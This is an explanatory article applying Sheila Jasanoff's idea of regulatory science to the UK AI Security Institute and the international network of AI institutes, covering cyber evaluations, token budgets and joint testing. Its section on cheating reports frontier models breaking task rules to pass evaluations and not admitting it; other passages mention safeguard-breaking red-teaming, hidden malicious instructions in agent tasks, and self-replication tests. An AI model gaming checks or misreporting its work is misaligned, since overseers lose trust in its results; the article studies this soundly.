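# The UK AI Security Institute and the international network of AI safety institutes as regulatory science bodies

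## What regulatory science is, and what the institutes are

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models, often before the companies that built them release them. Several other governments have set up similar institutes, which work together in an international network. The institutes employ scientists and publish research, but they do this work for ministers and officials who have to decide whether and how to respond to the models.

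Governments have long relied on science to control drugs, pesticides and air pollution. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies (the field that examines science as a social activity), calls this regulatory science. People produce it to support official decisions, and political and legal pressures shape what counts as good evidence. If the institutes do regulatory science, academic quality is not the only test of their work, and it matters a good deal who can hold them to account.

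### Jasanoff's contrast

American agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) need science to justify the restrictions they place on industry. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) described how the rulemaking process opens scientific claims to challenge. A finding that a chemical causes cancer rests on many small choices about doses, control groups and statistical models. Colleagues in the same discipline mostly accept such choices. Once a ban depends on the finding, the manufacturer has a strong reason to attack each of them, and the agency must then rebuild a scientific case that still looks plausible. Scientists, officials and interest groups compete over how to interpret the evidence and who has the right to do so.

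In 1987 Jasanoff still wrote of "policy-relevant science". *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (Nerlich, 2014), a short history of the term, traces the label "regulatory science" to Jasanoff's 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*. The book's title refers to scientific advisers, who in Jasanoff's view had become a fifth branch of American government, and its cases come mainly from the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A table in the fourth chapter contrasts regulatory science with research science, which scientists do to produce original findings and which their peers judge. Jasanoff tabulated the contrast again in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), and six points from that version can be used to compare regulatory science with the work of the AI institutes.

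| Point of comparison | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Original and significant "truths" | "Truths" relevant to policy |
| Products | Published papers | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished |
| Timetable | Open-ended | Statutory timetables, political pressure |
| Standards of validity | No fraud; methods that peers accept; statistical significance | No fraud; approved protocols and agency guidelines; legal tests of sufficient evidence |
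| Incentives | Professional recognition and advancement | Compliance with legal requirements |
| Accountability | Professional peers, through formal and informal peer review | Congress, courts and the media, through audits, site visits, regulatory peer review, judicial review and legislative oversight |

The difference in purpose explains much of the rest of the table. Jasanoff argued in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (1992) that researchers try to establish facts on which other researchers can build. Anyone who builds on a fact also tests it in a way. A regulator uses a fact to make a decision, and no later experiment builds on it, so its credibility depends on how the agency established it. This is why the right-hand column includes protocols, guidelines and audits.

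Regulators face time pressure in choosing methods as well as in producing results. The EPA had to decide how to measure a rat's exposure to formaldehyde, or the amount of asbestos fibre in the air of a building. Researchers normally negotiate such questions until a common practice emerges, but the agency often had to choose before then. The law could also require less certainty than a journal would. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the EPA could restrict industry on imperfect knowledge, since agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties".

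The entry for incentives, "compliance with legal requirements", means that somebody can compel the work. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must produce the safety studies the law requires, whether or not scientists find them interesting, and it faces consequences if they are missing.

### Boundary work and serviceable truth

Much of the conflict in regulatory science is over whether to call a question scientific or a matter of policy, because the label determines whether scientists or officials get to decide it. Gieryn (1983) used the term boundary work for the way scientists win authority and resources, and keep politicians out of their research, by contrasting science favourably with other activities. In Jasanoff's cases, officials, companies and campaigners also draw boundaries where it suits them. On this account, people create the boundary between science and policy as they give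 and take advice, rather than finding it already there. Jasanoff lists this among the book's main insights in a summary titled *Expertise and Regulatory Science*.

The EPA once treated the same set of principles as both policy and fact. In 1972 it wrote seven principles for identifying carcinogens and used them to cancel the registration of the pesticide DDT. Velsicol, which made the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane, later asked the agency to submit the principles to the National Academy of Sciences for peer review. The EPA responded by stressing how much policy they contained, yet in the proceedings against Velsicol's products it asked the judge to accept them as facts. By then there were seventeen principles, and by 1985 a White House science office had a list of thirty-one. According to Jasanoff, spelling out its reasoning mostly gave the EPA's opponents more to dispute, though the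 agency had expected it to make its decisions easier to defend.

If nobody can draw the boundary once and for all, a regulator cannot simply wait for an answer from pure science. It should look instead for what Jasanoff calls serviceable truth. *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) repeats the book's definition, which has a scientific part and a moral one. The knowledge must pass tests of scientific acceptability and support a reasoned decision. It must also assure the people exposed to a risk that their interests have not been sacrificed "on the altar of an impossible ...". Because of this second requirement, knowledge can be good enough for a minister and still not be serviceable.

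The FDA's review of sulfites, compounds that keep food from discolouring, comes close to the ideal. Doctors had reported acute allergic reactions, some of them fatal. An outside panel of experts first proposed warning labels. After holding a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, the panel decided that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere they ate. It instead recommended a ban on sulfites in some foods, notably fresh produce on salad bars, and the FDA agreed. Jasanoff notes that the evidence on the nature and size of the risk was far from conclusive, but the partial ban met no serious opposition.

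### A suspected carcinogen: Alar

Things went worse with daminozide, a plant growth regulator that Uniroyal sold as Alar. The EPA's pesticide office assessed the chemical and its breakdown product, UDMH. It concluded from the animal studies then available that Alar posed a significant cancer risk to humans and should come off the market promptly.

The EPA then had to submit its assessment to a scientific advisory panel of outside experts, which judged all the animal studies flawed and unfit for calculating a risk. The agency concluded that it could not act immediately and asked Uniroyal for further studies. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the EPA already had enough evidence and should not have deferred to the panel, but the court rejected the suit on procedural grounds. Uniroyal's new tests then apparently confirmed the earlier signs of cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council,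 a campaigning group, published its own alarming risk assessment, based partly on the studies the panel had rejected, and consumers believed it. Uniroyal withdrew Alar "voluntarily", under pressure from the market.

This case illustrates almost every entry in the regulatory column. The studies were done to decide what would happen to a product. The manufacturer ran the decisive ones at the agency's request, and a court, the press and shoppers all judged the outcome. But the dispute itself was about standards of validity. The panel asked whether the studies were sound enough to support a numerical estimate, while the pesticide office asked whether they were sound enough to justify protecting people in the meantime. Both questions were reasonable, but the panel's answer displaced the agency's. Jasanoff concluded that the scientific assessment had therefore in effect taken over the policy-maker's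 role, and environmentalists came to suspect the panel of siding with industry.

Jasanoff's remedy is negotiation, in which the agency and its advisers talk early and repeatedly, without pretending that the advisers deal only in facts. Her main evidence is a comparison between two EPA reviews of the air-quality standard for ozone. In the first, during the late 1970s, the agency fell out with its advisory board, sought a second opinion from a friendlier committee, and insisted that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy question outside the board's remit. In the next review, it let its advisers discuss that question, met them at least twice, and won their backing. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of negotiation. The EPA had also improved its risk assessment between the reviews, as Jasanoff concedes, and the better science alone might have won the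 advisers over.

### How sharp is the contrast?

Jasanoff's table also compares institutions, placing government and industry on one side and universities on the other. Alan Irwin and three co-authors took up Jasanoff's account in 1997. Demortain (2017), in *Expertise, Regulatory Science and the Evaluation of Technology and Risk*, draws on their paper to describe regulatory science as testing technologies and interpreting the results in a setting that is industrial, bureaucratic and academic at once. If the setting is this mixed, the table divides the institutions too sharply. The Alar case already showed this mixture, with agency staff, outside scientists and a manufacturer's laboratories all working on the same question.

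Jasanoff partly anticipated this in a footnote to the 1993 article, where she describes the two kinds of science as "ideal types" and adds that actual science seldom fits neatly into either. With that qualification, her account can no longer sort whole organisations or careers into one kind or the other.

The rules still differ, and Demortain gives an example of how much this can matter. In 2012 the FDA decided to keep permitting bisphenol A, a chemical that academic researchers had plausibly linked to breast cancer, low sperm counts and developmental disorders, in some studies at low doses. The agency left out most of this research or gave it little weight, largely because the laboratories did not comply with "good laboratory practice", a code that requires, among other things, a study director, a quality assurance unit, calibrated equipment and the retention of all raw data. The code does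 not define what makes a study of a chemical's risk valid. Many university laboratories do not follow it, and the laboratories that do tend to run standard tests at high doses. A study could therefore meet a journal's standards and still be discounted by the FDA, even though everyone involved was a scientist studying the same chemical.

After this correction, the six points work better as scales than as categories. A body can be near the regulatory end in its purpose and near the research end in its incentives.

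The accountability entry, with its Congress and courts, is American. *Regulatory science, europeanization, and the control of agrochemicals*, a later article by Rothstein, Irwin and colleagues, examines the control of farm chemicals in Britain under European rules. It reports that local institutional habits, judgements of expertise and established relationships of trust still mattered in a system that was supposed to be international and standardised. Applying the accountability entry to a British institute therefore means identifying whoever fills the role of Congress and the courts, which need not be a legislature or a judge.

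### The agencies' own sense of the term

Regulators use the same phrase for something simpler. In 2010 the FDA defined regulatory science as the science of developing new tools, standards and approaches for assessing the products the agency regulates (recorded in the National Academies' *Strengthening a Workforce for Innovative Regulatory Science in Therapeutics Development*, 2012). Nerlich traces an earlier Japanese version to Mitsuru Uchiyama, who wrote in 1987 of steering scientific and technological development towards human health. Used this way, the phrase is a favourable description of a field of work in which people take degrees and make careers.

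Jasanoff's sense is a claim about what happens to knowledge when decisions depend on it. The same toxicity test can be regulatory science in both senses, but an organisation can meet most or all of the agencies' sense just by building good methods of assessment. To meet Jasanoff's, it also needs official decisions that its results support, and some legal or political pressure on what counts as a result. The AI institutes fit the agencies' sense quite easily because they mostly develop tests, although the FDA's definition presupposes a regulated product. It is much less obvious whether they fit Jasanoff's.

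### The institutes

Jasanoff based the account on bodies that regulate chemicals, drugs and food. Its application to AI institutes is new and is not Jasanoff's.

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, when governments and AI companies met at a summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not as a separate regulator with its own statute. By 2025 it had more than a hundred technical staff.

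The institutes mainly evaluate models, using structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards can stop it from doing. Evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases a model is usually called pre-deployment testing. Developers grant access for it voluntarily.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government also narrowed its remit. It wanted the institute to concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

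The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) links AISI with its counterparts abroad and first met in November 2024. Its members include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In December 2025 the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

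## Testing models before release: the case for the resemblance

Purpose is the easiest of the six points of comparison for AISI to match. AISI says on its website that it studies the risks of advanced AI "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials use the institute's findings to make policy, and AI companies use them to decide how to release a model. Originality matters little for this purpose, since a minister could use a test result that confirms what every specialist already suspected about a model, even if a journal might reject it.

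The way AISI works is better evidence than its statement of purpose, which is easy to write. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, goes from a concern about national security to advice for the public.

### From a risk to a report

AISI tests models in areas it regards as critical to national security and public safety, and it has tracked their ability to carry out cyber-attacks since 2023. To measure that ability, it needs tasks with answers its staff can check. The basic tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit weaknesses in a simulated computer system to retrieve a "flag", a string of letters and numbers. The challenges range from beginner to expert level. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed human experts on over a third of them and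 relied on experts' estimates of completion times for the rest.

A single challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

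The testers then connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and read the results, because a language model on its own only produces text. They also cap the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, because each one uses computing power. Mythos Preview could use up to 50 million tokens on each of the harder challenges and up to 100 million on each attempt at a range.

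In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, testers ran each of the harder challenges five times and counted the flags the model captured. It succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It never finished another range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

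The last step is reporting. The UK government says AISI's findings go to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, and to national security bodies. In the public version of its Mythos evaluation, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and referred them to the government's National Cyber Security Centre. It conceded that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, since the test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI still judged the evidence good enough to act on, which is close to the scientific half of what Jasanoff calls serviceable truth.

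### Inspect

AISI wrote its own software for running evaluations, *Inspect*, and made it open source in the spring of 2024. It now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. Each Inspect evaluation has three parts. The dataset is a table that pairs each prompt with the right answer or with guidance for grading. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer, which can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer compares the answer with the target by matching text or using a model to grade it. If the model has to run code, Inspect adds a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other machines.

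The documentation includes a small capture-the-flag evaluation that takes a couple of dozen lines of code:

- Each entry in the dataset holds a challenge and the files to copy into the sandbox.
- The solver tells the model that it is playing capture the flag and gives it a command line and the programming language Python. The model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats the cycle until it submits an answer. It gets three attempts and at most 30 messages.
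- The scorer records a pass if the submitted answer contains the flag.

Suppose a model tries four challenges ten times each and succeeds on 100%, 80%, 30% and 10% of its attempts, for an average score of 55%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the uncertainty in such a score as a standard error, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates and *n* is the number of tasks. Here that is 42/√4, or about 21 percentage points. Running each challenge a hundred times would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from having only four challenges. AISI has the same problem with the hardest tasks in its real cyber suite, where only six would take an expert eight hours or more.

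Other testers have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, retired its own system after a three-month trial of the software, and AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the main code. *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact's funding request for a public collection of ready-made evaluations, lists CAISI, the research institute RAND and the model-testing non-profit METR among the collection's users. The applicants had an interest in naming many users, but there is independent support for Apollo's adoption of Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* encouraged others to follow, on the grounds that a common format makes tasks easier to share.

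All this fits the agencies' sense of regulatory science very well. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing needs the kind of institutions and shared tools that drug and car safety acquired in the twentieth century, and it mentions Inspect as an early publicly funded effort. The software counts for less under Jasanoff's sense, because the regulatory column of her table includes approved protocols and Inspect leaves the important choices to whoever runs the test. Two teams could both use the program correctly on the same task, set different token limits, and report different scores.

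### Results and release dates

AISI began testing models before release in early 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and AISI published the evaluations on 19 November and 18 December. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of trends across the more than 30 systems it had studied. Its methods included automatically graded questions, simulated environments, attacks by human experts on models' safeguards, and trials that measured how much a model helped people with a task.

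| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

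The self-replication tasks test skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. AISI notes that the tasks are simpler than the real actions and that success on them does not guarantee success outside the laboratory. The last row compares only two models. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

The report's form also resembles the regulatory column, where the products are studies and analyses that often go unpublished. AISI pooled results from its internal evaluations, left out the names of models and companies, and withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat those tests, which would be a serious defect in a journal article, but officials who work with AISI may not need to repeat them. AISI's 2026 cyber evaluations, however, did name the models and give their scores.

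Those evaluations also show that the pace of AI progress sets the timetable for testing. AISI tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. It calls this length the time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 and completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. AISI therefore had to revise its estimate of what Mythos Preview could do, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

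AISI published its first Mythos results within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. No statute set that deadline. The pressure came from the pace at which companies build and release models, so the case only partly matches Jasanoff's "statutory timetables, political pressure". But the timetable is still very different from the open-ended one of research science, because a warning about a model is much less useful once users and attackers have discovered the problem themselves.

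The speed did not end arguments over what the results meant. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, discussed sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. The same scores could support either alarm or calm, depending on what people thought they measured.

### The computing budget

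Test results depend heavily on how many tokens the testers allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, measured models' scores across a wide range of token budgets. About 8% of the tasks in the cyber suite were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

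A low token limit affects results most on the hardest tasks. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as *t* to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, where *t* is the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. An agent with a fixed budget runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and the testers record a failure that more computing might have turned into a success.

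The best models had a cyber time horizon of roughly two hours at 80% reliability with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

An official who reads that a model failed a dangerous task should therefore ask how much the testers spent. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it is a lower bound, and an attacker with more money might get further. Tokens are also getting cheaper, so the same budget could later produce a higher score. *The Inference Gap* argues that the European Union's AI Act and similar frameworks have the same problem, because they assume that a model's abilities are set during training, when spending more during use can raise them.

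Extra tokens do not improve results on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. METR (2026) similarly holds that a raw score is enough where further spending changes little, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, but it still uses the 2.5 million limit for its trend in time horizons, even though it knows this understates what the models can do. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. An official can use the small budget to track how quickly the risk is growing, but needs the large one to judge what a criminal could do with a model today.

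This is the strongest evidence on standards of validity. The token limit resembles the dose in an animal study, one of the small technical choices that, in Jasanoff's account, colleagues mostly accept until a decision depends on them. METR has to choose a limit too, and it is not part of a government, so having to make the choice does not make AISI's work regulatory. But AISI chooses partly by asking what decision the number has to support, which suggests that its work is regulatory.

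### Cheating

A budget that is too small makes a model look weaker than it is, and cheating can make it look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI used a language model to search the records of its cyber capability evaluations and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat.

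The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's overall ability.

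The scorer in the small Inspect example checks whether the answer contains the flag, so a model that obtained the flag by a forbidden route would pass. An official would then believe that the model had a skill it had not demonstrated. Asking the model would not reliably reveal the cheating, because models did not consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not always mention it either.

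AISI says that its staff check for cheating by manually reviewing the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published result. An official who relies on such a score is also relying on the reviewers' judgement of what the model did. The FDA's preferred laboratories keep all their raw data partly so that someone can check it later, and the transcripts make a similar check possible. But reviewers can only catch a shortcut if they recognise it, and more capable models may find less obvious ones.

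The checking also takes time. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that faster release cycles could leave outside testers too little time to verify their results. A university group could delay its paper until it had finished checking, but if AISI delays, the company may release the model in the meantime.

### Is this just ordinary research?

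A sceptic could accept all of this and still call it ordinary research by government employees. Scientists elsewhere also worry about sample sizes and faulty instruments, and AISI's staff publish in leading journals. For example, five of the ten authors on a study of political persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025 had posts at AISI.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and choosing a better prompt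 increased it by as much as 27%. Making a model ten times larger added about 1.6 points, and tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

By Jasanoff's table, this study is research science. It addressed a general question, what makes conversation with an AI persuasive, and went through peer review. It included several of the most advanced models as of May 2025, but the journal did not publish the results until more than six months later. The Mythos evaluation tested what one product could do, and AISI published it within two weeks.

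Both came from the same institute. Jasanoff's account allows this because her contrast applies to pieces of work, so one body can do both kinds. The persuasion study began as one kind and became the other when AISI reused it in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, alongside a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters and two trials of AI as a source of political information. AISI used this evidence to tell policymakers that models were becoming more persuasive, but that its early research had found no resulting rise in belief in misinformation.

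The report that policymakers received was a little simpler and less cautious than the peer-reviewed article. In the report, AISI wrote that persuasiveness increased with size both in open-source models and in closed models from the leading companies. In the article, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable increase among models that developers had refined by their own methods. They estimated an increase of 0.3 points for a tenfold increase in scale, with a plausible range from −1.2 to 1.9.

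## The international network and its shared test methods

AISI sets its own token limits and decides what counts as cheating. In regulatory science, an agency often settles these matters in advance, through the approved protocols and official guidelines listed in Jasanoff's table. A laboratory that follows good laboratory practice knows before it starts which records the FDA will expect. The Network is the most likely source of similar rules for AI testing, since its members have been trying since 2024 to agree on how to test a model.

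At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes. The Network first met in San Francisco that November. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that members signed a mission statement and reviewed a first joint test there. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator. They met in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first best-practice document.

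### One model, three scores

For the first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They knew the tests were probably too easy for it, but they wanted to compare methods rather than learn about the model. The Network published the scores in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024).

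| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (% correct) | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, which balances precision and recall) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to their token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text.

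The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. No team had made a mistake, but each had measured something slightly different, and an official who received only one of the scores would not have known that. An approved protocol is meant to prevent this.

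The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran over 6,000 newly translated prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Another model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked the grades. The human and automated grades differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. These disagreements most often arose when the tested model gave a warning but then provided the harmful information anyway, and the automated grader accepted the answer.

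Even with a better grader, some problems would have remained, because the same request could be misuse in one member's jurisdiction and legal in another's. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

### The exercise on AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. It tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cyber-attacks.

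*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's strand, which tested a large closed model and a smaller open one, both anonymised, in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks, all using simulated tools. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some tasks asked openly for criminal help, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. The rest were innocent requests that needed care, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which included a password.

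The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, but these figures are hard to interpret because an agent had to refuse a criminal task to pass it, while refusing an innocent task counted as a failure. The French team concluded that testers should examine each type of task separately. The Canadian team found that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying them out in Farsi. The team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

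Some human graders always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. The graders also had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two models used as automated judges disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases.

AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests in the cyber strand (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They used two open models and two public sets of hacking challenges. All three started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with the same tools and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). They then varied one setting at a time, so the differences between testers were now deliberate.

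The choice of benchmark affected success most. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made little difference, but raising the temperature lowered the success rate of one of the two models. Errors in the test caused some failures. The instructions for one task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but newer models in AISI's own tests solved some tasks only with much higher limits. If the Network had made 2.5 million tokens its official limit in 2025, testers who followed it could have been underestimating new models within a year. The Network instead advised testers to find the point at which extra tokens stop helping a comparable model. That is sensible advice for a fast-changing technology, but it leaves each tester to choose the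 limit, which an approved protocol would normally fix.

### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the published roles of all ten members in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK helped lead every exercise and ran models in each. Canada and Kenya have no record of running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring.

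The published record may leave out some of the work, and Canada may have chosen its role, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, whoever writes a common protocol also decides what counts as harm for everyone who uses it. They propose that each participant:

- lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring;
- receive access to the models and computing power directly, on written terms that last several years;
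- be free to publish separately and to go on using the data and tools it helped build.

Under these changes, the leading institutes would lose some control and might have to spend more money. Members would also be able to repeat one another's tests, which is how the three institutes found the faults in their maths scores in 2024.

Singapore and South Korea have since worked together on more equal terms. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), their institutes tested how agents handled sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee, and both contributed scenarios, software and scoring criteria.

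### From consensus to guidance

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. The Network agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before testing and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance, and choose settings to match. They should check their results for faults, report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

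Few testers would object to any of this. The five questions that members left open are more contentious:

- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- How much should they publish about methods that could help someone misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
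- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to models alone?

The first question matters most for regulation, because an official needs some explanation of how a high score could lead to harm before using it to justify a restriction. On the second, the French institute later advised evaluators to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice, which is very close to the purpose of regulatory science as Jasanoff uses the term.

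The best-practice document of July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is more specific but narrower. It is for outside testers who use existing, automatically graded tests, mainly of what a model can do. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, or trials that measure how much a model helps people, which excludes AISI's cyber ranges and much of its work on biological misuse. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which the EPA had tried to standardise with its principles for identifying carcinogens.

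In its guidance, the Network advises testers to divide their questions into three separate sets. Testers often improve a model's score by rewriting the prompt and adjusting settings. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, they may simply fit the prompt to those questions. With 200 questions, a tester might use 4 for first experiments, 146 for trying out prompts and settings, and 50 for the final score. The tester must not look at those 50 until the tuning is finished, and should record every setting tried, including those discarded.

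Using fewer questions makes the estimate less precise. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard error with 50 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for all 200. The Network calls the proportions a rule of thumb and notes that a tester with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

In the document, the Network also advises testers to keep full logs and to check automated graders against human judgements on a sample of answers. It goes further on validity than the code of good laboratory practice by asking testers to justify the claim that a test measures what they say it measures. But the FDA could discount a study that broke the code, whereas the Network has no procedure for approving a test and no penalty for ignoring its advice. Its guidance can make results easier to compare, but it would determine which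 results are acceptable only if a regulator adopted it.

### A name without "safety"

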